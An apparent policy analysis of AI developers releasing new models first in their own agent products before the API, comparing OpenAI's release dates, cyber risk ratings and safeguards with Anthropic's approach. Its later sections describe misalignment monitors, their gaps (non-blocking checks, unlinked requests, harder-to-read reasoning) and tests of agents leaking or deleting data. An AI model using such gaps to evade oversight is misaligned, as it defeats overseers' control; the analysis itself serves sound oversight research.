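# Releasing AI models first in the developer's own agent product: does it work as a safety measure?

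## What it means to release a model first in the developer's own product

A developer can release a new AI model to the public in two main ways. It can put the model in a first-party product, meaning one it makes and runs itself, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Or it can sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model on the developer's servers or a cloud provider's. Some developers release the model in their own product first. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, for instance, paying users of ChatGPT and Codex got the model a day before API customers did. The first-party stage is the period when the public can use a new model only through its developer's own products, and the API delay is the number of days until the model is generally available through the API.

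OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), gave a safety reason for waiting, saying that API deployments "require different safeguards". A less flattering explanation is that exclusive access to the model helps sell the product. Choosing between these explanations depends partly on where each part of an agent runs and who can change it.

### One request, from the user to the model and back

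Suppose a programmer opens Codex in a terminal and types "fix the bug in the auth module" (the code that handles log-ins), an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. The model cannot do this alone, because it takes in and produces text but cannot open a file or run a test. It needs a harness, the software around a model that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written from inside OpenAI, describes how the model and the harness interact.

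1. The harness, running on the programmer's own computer, assembles a request. It gathers the standing instructions for that model, a list of tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, the working directory, and last the sentence the programmer typed.
2. The harness sends all this to an API on OpenAI's servers. The server arranges the pieces into a prompt and adds a system message whose content OpenAI controls. The instructions and the list of tools come from the user's side.
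3. The model, also on OpenAI's servers, produces either a closing message or a tool call, such as a command to run the tests.
4. The harness runs the command on the programmer's computer, adds the output to the request and sends everything back. The loop repeats until the model produces a closing message, and one turn can take hundreds of tool calls.

All the linked requests and actions in this piece of work make up a session. The main result is changed code on the programmer's disk, which OpenAI does not control.

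Codex reaches the model through the same sort of interface that OpenAI sells to everybody else. When a programmer switches to another company's coding agent, the software that calls the model is that company's. The company composes the instructions, picks the tools, sets the permissions and knows who the user is. OpenAI receives the requests under the company's account and may have little to connect them to individual users. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can attach an identifier for each end user, but if it does not, suspicious activity by one of them can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

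Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. In a first-party product, the developer supplies the model, the harness and many of the tools, while through the API it supplies only the model and perhaps a few tools. Even in its own product, the developer's control is incomplete. Codex confines its own command-running tool to a sandbox, which limits the files and networks that commands can access, but Bolin notes that tools the user adds from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

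The harness also affects how capable the model is. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, cites an earlier result in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5 raised its score on a set of coding problems from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored in a single attempt. A first-party stage therefore tests a model in one harness, and the API release then makes it available in all the others, where it may behave quite differently.

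In practice, people can sometimes use the model outside the developer's product. On the day GPT-5.5 came out, before it was available through the API, the programmer Willison (2026) used a Codex login to send it prompts from his own command-line tool, as he describes in *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*. OpenAI accepted this kind of use, and one of its employees had said publicly some weeks earlier that the company wanted people to use their subscriptions in other companies' harnesses too.

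### The order in which access can widen

Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with the developer losing some control at each step towards openness. The scale needs a few more steps to cover agents.

| Who gets the model | Who runs the harness and the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The developer runs both | Who uses it, for what, and whether use continues at all |
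| Vetted organisations | The developer runs the model; either side may run the harness | Admission, terms and permitted uses, customer by customer |
| Users of the first-party product | The developer writes the harness, which often runs on the user's computer; the developer runs the model | Model version, default permissions, checks on requests and outputs, user accounts |
| API customers | The customer runs the harness; the developer runs the model | Model version, checks on requests and outputs, customer accounts |
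| Customers of cloud resellers | The customer runs the harness; the model runs on the cloud provider's servers | Which versions the reseller may offer, and whatever else their contract provides |
| Anyone who downloads the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The downloader runs both | The wording of the licence |

Few launches follow these steps one at a time. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and then, as 9to5Mac reported, announced it for ChatGPT plans, the API and Amazon's cloud together, with no separate first-party stage. Vetted access (for people or organisations the developer has checked and approved) can also run alongside the other steps. When OpenAI began a programme for approved security professionals in February 2026, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), paying users already had GPT-5.3-Codex in its products.

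Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often give their most advanced systems to employees first, and that far less is public about how they decide to do this than about their external releases.

The developer loses the most control at the bottom of the table, when it releases the weights, because it can no longer withdraw access. It can still do so with API customers. According to its documentation, OpenAI can suspend a user or an entire organisation. For customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not store their requests and outputs, it can also block single requests, even partway through an answer. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, also makes its main distinction between open weights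 and restricted access, a category that includes proprietary products, controlled APIs and cloud platforms. Under that classification, a model that moves from Codex to the API stays in the same category, so anyone who defends the first-party stage on safety grounds has to show how the two kinds of access differ in ways that matter for safety.

### How "staged release" changed its meaning

In 2019 OpenAI used the phrase "staged release" differently, to mean publishing smaller versions of a model before larger ones. GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, came in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). OpenAI published the weights of the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November. In its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts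 of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it held back the larger models for fear of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

OpenAI used the nine months for research, much of it done by partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, which scored 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI considered the last increase small enough to support going ahead with the release. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. It is doubtful that withholding the model prevented anything. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated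 GPT-2, and MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made the caution moot.

Each stage of OpenAI's 2019 release made a stronger model permanently available to everyone. OpenAI could not recall the weights, and because they ran on other people's machines, it had no record of how people used them. If a model instead stays on the developer's servers, the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access, which is how *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes what the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access. A company can now keep the model the same and gradually give more people access to it.

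The older term "staged release" is now also used for hosted models, but Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, complained in his post *Staged release* that it has no precise definition there. It could mean offering a weaker version first, admitting few users at first, or leaving out some functions, such as letting customers retrain the model on their own data. Admitting few users at first is related to a canary release, in which engineers compare a small share of users with the rest.

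A first-party stage is a release that withholds some forms of access. It does not keep the number of users small when every paying ChatGPT subscriber can join. It also fits poorly with Stein-Perlman's tentative proposal to withhold retraining and powerful scaffolding (an older word for roughly what a harness is) until the developer had found and fixed the problems. Releasing a model first in a coding agent withholds the bare model but gives users the model inside a strong harness. That harness may be the strongest there is because, as a commenter under the post suggested, a lab may have trained its model to use its own scaffolding.

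Releasing a model first in the developer's own product keeps it out of other people's harnesses and, to some extent, limits bulk automation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex because it would let customers automate the model at scale. A first-party stage therefore does very little to hinder one skilled attacker with a good agent, but it should do more against someone who wants to run thousands of copies from their own software.

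Stein-Perlman was sceptical of staged release for small advances, at least until models came near dangerous capabilities. They now have by OpenAI's own classification, which lists GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. He also thought staged release was unnecessary for a lab that did everything else well, but doubted that any lab did. How well a lab does everything else still matters, because staged release is most useful to a developer whose pre-release tests miss things.

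### The safety claims, the commercial claim and what would count as evidence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built to work unattended for very long periods saw unwanted behaviour that no existing test had caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the model and its monitoring, and then restored access for a limited group. It credits this to a deployment that was limited and monitored. The episode is a good argument for starting small. But it happened among staff, so it doesn't show whether keeping a model in a public product before opening the API adds anything. The account also combines three claims, about monitoring, rollback and early detection, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

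The monitoring claim is that a developer can see more of what a model does in the developer's own product than through the API. Server-side monitoring, which checks requests and outputs where the model runs, is possible in both. The product can add client telemetry, which is data the harness reports from the user's side, such as whether the user refused a command or interrupted the agent. A signal that exists only in the product would support the claim if it had exposed a case of misuse or misbehaviour. Finding that requests carry nearly all the useful information would weaken the claim. This is plausible because, in a loop like the one Bolin describes, each request contains the earlier commands and their results.

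The rollback claim is that a developer can more easily return users to an earlier version after a fault if only its own product depends on the new one. Records of actual rollbacks would help test this by comparing the hours from discovery to repair in the developer's own product with those for API customers, whose software may break when the model changes. Two facts weaken the claim: the developer can also suspend API accounts, and a rollback cannot repair some damage, such as the loss of files an agent has already deleted from a user's disk.

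The detection claim is that this stage reveals faults before more people encounter them. Checking it requires knowing who first noticed a fault, when they noticed it, and whether it was fixed before the API opened. If employees caught the fault before this stage, it counts as evidence for staff testing instead. If the API opened only a day later, there was little time to catch anything. It would also help to find a widening condition, which is a test written down beforehand that the model must pass before more people get access. OpenAI had a loose one in 2019, when it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan to release the largest GPT-2.

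The commercial claim, contrary to all three, is that the delay mainly sells the product. Companies do have this incentive. Willison notes that subscriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic give access to their models at a steep discount to API prices, so users who subscribe for a new model have a reason to stay. But the incentive is weak evidence, since a company can profit from a delay that also prevents harm. Better evidence would be that a company timed its delays to the market and ignored the risk, by holding back harmless models, releasing dangerous ones everywhere at once, or opening an API with no new safeguard. On that last point, the GPT-5.5 release somewhat supports the safety explanation, because on the day the API opened, OpenAI (2026) updated the model's system card, its public safety document, to cover the API's safeguards.

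OpenAI lets programmers use their subscriptions in other harnesses, which fits poorly with both explanations. A company trying to tie programmers to its own agent would be unlikely to allow this, and a company that relied on its own harness for monitoring would also have reason to refuse. A wish to sell subscriptions, whichever harness people use, explains the policy better.

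## Establishing what was held back, from whom and for how long

Between September 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI's delay in opening models to API customers ranged from zero to 27 days. The longest delay was for a coding model that the company considered less dangerous than several it later opened to those customers within about a day.

Except for GPT-6.2, the API dates in the table below come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), a dated list of additions to the API. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 for its products and the API together in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates that launch to 17 November.

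The risk ratings follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) defines High capability in cybersecurity as removing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

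| Model | In OpenAI's products | In the API | API delay | Cyber rating | Reason given for the order | Earlier access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 Sep 2025 | 23 Sep 2025 | 8 days | Below High | — | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 Nov 2025 | 4 Dec 2025 | About 16 days | Below High | — | — |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 Dec 2025 | 14 Jan 2026 | 27 days | Below High | API access had to be enabled "safely" | — |
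| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early Feb 2026 | 24 Feb 2026 | About 3 weeks | High | The API allows automation at scale | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 24 Apr 2026 | 1 day | High | The API needs "different safeguards" | Nearly 200 partners |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 8 days at most | Below Critical | A government request | Vetted organisations |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3–4 Sep 2026 | From 3 Sep 2026 | Close to none | Critical | Cyber risk and computing capacity | Staff, then vetted organisations |
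| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 Nov 2026 | 17 Nov 2026 | None | — | — | — |

Some of these dates are approximate. The 18 November date for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from the system card, and the launch may have come slightly later. The Decoder places GPT-5.3-Codex only in "early February". 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* gives only the month for GPT-5.6, so the API delay was at most eight days.

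A changelog date also doesn't prove that a model was available to everyone. OpenAI's API changelog entry for GPT-6 Astra is dated 3 September, but on that day its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) described the model as "not yet generally available". The entry shows only that some customers could call the model through the API, or were about to.

### The separate coding models

Only the four models with "Codex" in their names had delays that certainly lasted more than a day. During the delays for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex, developers of rival coding agents could use the corresponding general model through the API and lacked only the version with extra training for agentic coding. GPT-5 had been in the API since 7 August 2025, more than five weeks before GPT-5-Codex appeared, and GPT-5.2 arrived there a week before GPT-5.2-Codex reached Codex.

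The extra training did matter for security. In *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), OpenAI described sharp jumps on a test of professional-level hacking challenges with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. The API delays for those models were 8, 16 and 27 days, as one would expect if OpenAI took more care as the risk rose. But three models are weak evidence of a trend, and the longest delay included Christmas and New Year, which may have lengthened it.

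OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggest a possible reason for preferring its own product, though they don't present it as one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) separates safeguards trained into the model from those built into Codex, such as the sandbox and limits on network access. In the cloud version of Codex, the agent works in an isolated container with the network off by default, while another company's harness may have none of these safeguards.

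That is a decent reason to think the model is safer inside Codex, but a poor reason for a delay of eight or sixteen days, because waiting doesn't add a sandbox to anyone else's software. If the missing sandbox were the problem, OpenAI would have had to require API customers to use one or keep the API closed.

With GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI did connect the order of release to safety. It gave paying users the model immediately and said it was "working towards safely enabling access" for API users in the coming weeks. It acknowledged that the model was below the High level but said it was planning as though each new model could reach it. OpenAI had added safeguards "in the model and in the product", but the launch post doesn't identify any that the API still lacked, so an outsider can't tell from it why API users had to wait 27 days.

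The same post illustrates how much a skilled person can do without waiting for an API. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, was using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, along with other coding agents, to study a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. He first asked the model outright to find the vulnerability, then tried a larger number of repeated prompts, but neither worked. He then had it set up a local test environment and feed the software many malformed inputs. Within a week, the work had led to previously unknown vulnerabilities, which he reported to React's developers.

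GPT-5.3-Codex is the strongest example of an API delay made for safety. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. *GPT-5.3-Codex Released*, a blogger's summary of the launch, lists it as available on paid ChatGPT plans in the Codex app, command line, editor extension and website while OpenAI worked on enabling the API safely. Fortune reported that OpenAI was worried about customers automating the model at scale, which is a more specific reason than any OpenAI had given before.

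Even so, OpenAI opened the API after about three weeks, a shorter delay than for GPT-5.2-Codex, which had the lower rating. The one-line changelog entry of 24 February has no mention of a new safeguard. OpenAI's documentation describes user identifiers and account suspensions, which would fit a worry about automation. The delay may well have been for putting these in place, but OpenAI didn't say so when it announced API access.

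OpenAI released no more separate Codex models after that. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Romain Huet said the company had combined Codex and its main model from GPT-5.4 onwards. GPT-5.4 entered the API on 5 March, apparently the same day as its general launch.

After the merger, delaying API access withheld more from customers. They could still use GPT-5.2 while GPT-5.2-Codex was held back, but while GPT-5.5 was held back they had no access to OpenAI's best model at all. This is probably a better explanation for the fall in API delays than a change in risk, since OpenAI's risk ratings were rising at the time.

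### One day for GPT-5.5

OpenAI said that API deployments of GPT-5.5 needed different safeguards and that it was working with partners and customers on the security requirements for serving the model at scale. In a thread on the company's developer forum, now titled *GPT-5.5 is here! Available in the API, Codex and ChatGPT today*, one of the first replies pointed out that the model was not in the API and asked when it would be. A later reply announced that it had become available there, which happened on 24 April according to OpenAI's update to the launch post.

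A company can't design and test a new set of safeguards in a day. The launch post already listed the API's prices and how much text the model would accept there, so most of the preparation must have happened earlier. OpenAI may have used the extra day for final checks, or just staggered the launch. The API may still need different safeguards, but that doesn't mean the public needed to use the model in Codex first.

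Some API safeguards weren't ready when the API opened, either. On 4 June OpenAI began letting customers get moderation scores (ratings of possibly harmful content) in the same response as the model's answer. On 23 June it added a dashboard that showed customers their blocked requests, sorted by end user. Both features help companies find abuse among their own users, but customers had been building on GPT-5.5 for weeks without them.

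People outside OpenAI had already used GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in Codex. Nearly 200 early-access partners had given feedback. One of them, the drug-discovery company Axiom Bio, described running the model "in our harness". The launch post also quotes Michael Truell, the head of Cursor, whose coding agent competes with Codex, comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on the long tasks his users delegate. The one-day stage therefore kept the model from API customers whom OpenAI had not picked, but at least one other company had already run it in its own harness.

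OpenAI also offered verified security professionals less restricted access to GPT-5.5's cyber abilities through Trusted Access for Cyber, "starting with Codex". Everyone else got stricter automated checks on cyber requests, which OpenAI admitted some users might find annoying, and added protections against repeated misuse.

### Vetted organisations before everyone else

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI applied the restriction earlier. The company later released GPT-6 Astra first to members of Daybreak, its programme for approved cyber defenders, and 9to5Mac wrote that this echoed its release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, attributes the initial limits on GPT-5.6 to a request from the US government.

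A government request like this can explain why only a few organisations had the model at first. It does much less to explain why a developer would release a model in its own product before the API. A public launch in ChatGPT reaches an enormous number of unvetted people, and a government worried about who has the model would have little reason to prefer that to a controlled API release. For GPT-5.6, any remaining gap between the product and API releases therefore needs an explanation other than the government's request.

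OpenAI had more time to prepare for Astra's release than the public dates suggest. In a post for business customers, *GPT‑6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, OpenAI says its staff had the model weeks before launch. According to Axios, the company slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that Astra's cyber capabilities could reach the Critical threshold. On 3 September it gave the first organisations access and promised wider access "over the coming days".

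The wider release followed very quickly. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that by 4 September the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, had said the rollout had also reached the Plus plan. Plus subscribers could use Astra in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's agent for longer jobs, but using it in the ordinary chat window required a Pro plan, which started at $100 a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the rollout "messy", and the company compensated paying users for each day they went without the model.

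API customers seem to have got access at about the same time. In the developer forum's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* thread, people first complained about waiting, then reported that the model had arrived, and then that it had "apparently landed in the API too". By the following week, OpenAI described Astra as available in Work, Codex and the API. The vetted stage also extended beyond OpenAI's own software, since Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said on launch day that it was building Astra into Devin's harness.

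Safety was one reason for the limited start, but an OpenAI spokesperson also pointed to computing capacity and described Astra as a very large model, according to Notebookcheck. A capacity shortage would explain why some subscribers had to wait longer than others, and it is unrelated to whether the API is riskier than Codex.

OpenAI disclosed much more about its safeguards for Astra than it had for the Codex models. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes classifiers (smaller models that sort material into categories) that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. When these checks interrupt a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. The API entry for Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* says the monitoring covers supported requests and can raise an alert or stop a conversation.

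This is an example of what "different safeguards" can mean. In Codex, OpenAI can ask the user a question on screen. A customer's program may have nobody watching, and OpenAI doesn't control what the program shows, so stopping is the safer default. But OpenAI could build both versions before launch, and apparently did.

OpenAI's products also have a reviewing model, Auto-review, that can refuse an agent's request to take a risky step. OpenAI tested it on difficult computer tasks in which the agent might expose confidential information, share something too widely or delete data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, produced unwanted outcomes in 22.0% of cases without the reviewer and 4.3% with it. For Astra, the figures were 2.4% and 1.8%.

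Those numbers are the best evidence in any of these launches that the developer's own harness can make a model safer, but the size of the advantage depends on the model. Auto-review removed about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on this test, but only about a quarter of Astra's, because Astra made far fewer to begin with. OpenAI ran the test itself and designed it to be hard, so the figures are weak evidence of failure rates in ordinary use.

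OpenAI opened the API to Astra before customers had something similar to Auto-review, though it could have waited if it had considered Auto-review essential. On 10 September it began a public beta of its Agents API, through which customers can rent a version of the Codex harness that OpenAI manages. It added automatic review there for eligible projects on 30 October, eight weeks after Astra entered the API.

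OpenAI released its next few models in its agent products and the API on the same day: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.1 Sol's rollout in Work and Codex started with Pro users, so some API customers probably had it before Plus subscribers did. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Sol began to arrive in the ordinary chat window on 7 October, fifteen days after its API release.

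GPT-6.2 followed the same pattern in November. It had no API delay, even though OpenAI had tightened its cyber safeguards enough that they might hinder some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

### Anthropic's order

Anthropic, by contrast, did not release its most capable models first in Claude Code, its own agent product. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for securing their software, and cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, and offered it through the API and several cloud providers from the first day.

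For the general release, Anthropic relied on rerouting, in which a less capable model than the one the user chose answers flagged requests. This safeguard works whichever harness sends the request, so Anthropic had less need to keep the model in its own product temporarily. OpenAI eventually took a similar approach with Astra, except that its model refuses the most sensitive requests.

Anthropic's example shows that a developer can worry a great deal about cyber misuse and still see no need for a first-party stage, though it doesn't prove that such a stage is useless. Anyone defending the stage has to explain what it would have added to vetted access and checks on individual requests.

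### Whether the delay follows the risk

Across all eight OpenAI releases, the API delay doesn't grow with the assessed risk. It grew over the first three coding models, all rated below High, then fell to about three weeks for the first model rated High, a day for GPT-5.5 and almost nothing for the first model rated Critical. If the delay were OpenAI's main protection against dangerous capabilities, a sensible policy would be nearly the reverse.

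A reasonable defence is that a developer has to build safeguards for the API only once and can then improve them, so later models should need shorter delays. OpenAI says that it introduced cyber-specific safeguards with GPT-5.2 and built on them in later releases, and that Astra's protections extend those for GPT-5.6 Sol. On this view, the API's safeguards were behind Codex's in early 2026 and have since caught up.

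The dates fit the defence, but they alone can't confirm it because they also fit two other explanations. The merger of the coding and general models made delays more expensive at about the same time, and a wish to sell Codex subscriptions could have produced the longer delays. A developer could make its case much easier to judge by stating at launch which safeguard the API lacks and announcing when that safeguard is ready. OpenAI came closest to this with its updated system card for GPT-5.5.

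The API delay also doesn't measure precautions taken before a public launch. Judged only from its public release onward, Astra looks like OpenAI's most careless launch, although the company had slowed it for testing and let staff use the model for weeks beforehand. A comparison of releases therefore needs the dates when staff, partners and vetted organisations each got access, as well as the two public dates.

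OpenAI still withholds some abilities for much longer than it withholds models. At launch, Astra helped review and patch code but refused to write working demonstrations of an exploit. Approved defenders got GPT-6 Cyber, a model for reproducing vulnerabilities in authorised test environments, on 5 November, 63 days after Astra's launch. The equivalent model for GPT-5.6 came 29 days after the general API release. OpenAI offers both of these models through the API, so for its most sensitive cyber work it now relies on knowing who the customer is instead of keeping the model in Codex.

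## Checking what the developer can see in its own product

A developer can look for seven kinds of signal that people are misusing a new model or that the model itself is misbehaving. Only two depend on the developer's own harness: the user's approvals and interruptions, and the state of the sandbox. The developer can get most of the others from any customer's traffic if it sets the right conditions for using the API.

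| Signal | Does it need the first-party harness? | What server-side monitoring gives | What a contract could require of API customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked sessions | No, but the harness makes linking easy | The conversation so far, in most requests; linking requests reliably takes a shared marker | A session identifier, or API features that keep a conversation together |
| Approvals and interruptions | Yes | Traces, such as a mention of a refused command in the next request | Reports from the customer's harness, which the developer can't easily check |
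| Command results | No | Whatever the harness sends back to the model | Logs of output that the harness shortened or never sent |
| Sandbox state | Yes | Only what the instructions or error messages mention | A sandbox, and logs of the actions it blocked |
| Account identity | No, a login is enough | The paying account | An identifier for each end user |
| User reports | No, but the product needs a way to send them | Nothing | A duty to collect reports and pass them on |
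| Model reasoning | No | The reasoning itself, as the model produces it | Permission to keep it for later review |

A harness can also record more than its developer receives. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex for its own staff, says Codex can log the user's prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, tool results, and network connections that the sandbox allowed or blocked. Ordinary logs may show that a file changed, but they seldom show why an agent changed it. When ordinary security software raises an alarm about Codex on an employee's computer, an AI reviewer reads the Codex logs to work out what the employee had asked for and passes its analysis to the security team.

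OpenAI is acting here as the users' employer, though. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Running Codex Safely* that Codex exports the logs to a system the customer chooses, and that command-line users have to switch this on. OpenAI doesn't say that it collects the same records from ordinary subscribers. Anthropic also offers large customers transcripts of the Claude Code sessions on their employees' machines, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Anyone judging a first-party stage needs to know which records reach the developer, because logs that stay on a customer's server don't help the developer decide whether to open the API.

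### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

The best evidence that a developer learns more from its own product comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied how much people let agents do on their own. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, but had to analyse them one at a time because it had no reliable way to tell which API requests belonged to the same session. In Claude Code, it could link the requests and follow a session from start to finish, and one of its analyses there covered 500,000 sessions.

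Because Anthropic could see whole sessions, it could measure how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started work to when it stopped. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than roughly 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase stayed smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it.

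Anthropic could also count how often people stepped in. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users had stopped checking each step and were watching for trouble instead. Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

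On the API, Anthropic had to infer human involvement from text. Claude judged whether a person seemed to be involved in each tool call, and it answered yes for 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw a person where there was none. The figures are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in the requests. A customer's staff may also review the agent's work afterwards, where Anthropic can't see them. Anthropic estimated in the same way that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Counting actual approvals and interruptions is better than relying on estimates like these.

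It is less clear how much the better data helps with safety. As users gain experience, more of them approve everything automatically, so the developer gets fewer judgments on individual actions. Interruptions become more common but are hard to interpret. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have stopped something dangerous, but a developer tracking a new model's interruption rate would mostly learn whether users found it slow or confused. That can expose faults in the model but won't expose many attackers, because they have no reason to interrupt an agent that is doing what they want.

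A single tool call also reveals some of its context. Anthropic's classifier received each call with the customer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. It did not receive the rest of the session, such as what the agent did next or what a second agent was doing on the same job.

Releasing a model first in its own coding agent shows a developer one kind of work in detail but very little about other kinds of work. Anthropic warns that people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering, and that findings from it may not hold for other products. On the API, software engineering made up only about half of the tool calls. The riskier groups of API calls included moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory and retrieving patients' medical records, which are unlikely to turn up much in a coding agent. Anthropic found these calls by looking at the API, though it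 couldn't tell whether the actions were real or simulated, and it believed that many apparent data thefts were tests.

The study examined ordinary use, and Anthropic reports no case in which an approval or an interruption revealed misuse or misbehaviour. The study's method would also have missed a lone abuser, because it excludes groups of activity that only a few customers share. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and could tell that they came from about 235,000 people. For the API, it had been unable to measure even how experienced the users were.

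### What OpenAI monitors in other companies' harnesses

OpenAI has since given its own API part of what Anthropic was missing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment, and that this takes significant computing power. Inference means running the model, so the claim covers every request in which Astra uses tools, whichever company wrote the harness. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says OpenAI based the system on the one it uses internally.

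The monitor checks for signs that an agent has misunderstood its instructions while doing something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. It runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so the agent may finish an action before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo that action.

OpenAI's possible responses to a concern depend on how the customer's software keeps track of the conversation. Its newer interface, the Responses API, has three features for carrying a conversation from one request to the next: preserving the model's earlier reasoning, keeping a connection open, and letting OpenAI condense a long history. If the customer uses any of these, OpenAI can recognise the next request as a continuation and block it, according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*. Otherwise, OpenAI still checks the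 requests but can only send an alert, and only to customers that have set up a way to receive one. It doesn't run this monitor on its older interface, Chat Completions.

The gap in Chat Completions matters little for Astra, which can call tools only through the Responses API, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. But OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about which requests are monitored. The help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists requests as monitored only if they use one of the three features. If the help page is right, "all tool-using inference" is too broad.

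OpenAI has shown that a developer can link API requests when customers use features that carry a conversation from one request to the next. It could require customers to use those features to get access to a new model. Anthropic's trouble with sessions is therefore a good argument for stricter API rules, but a weaker one for keeping the model in Claude Code or Codex.

The monitor also relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning is therefore a weaker signal in both Codex and the API.

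### Knowing who sent a request

When people sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, OpenAI can connect their activity in the two products. OpenAI planned to use this connection for its extra checks on cybersecurity and biology requests to GPT-5.6. If an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may check everything that account sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models for a while, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex can also affect requests in ChatGPT.

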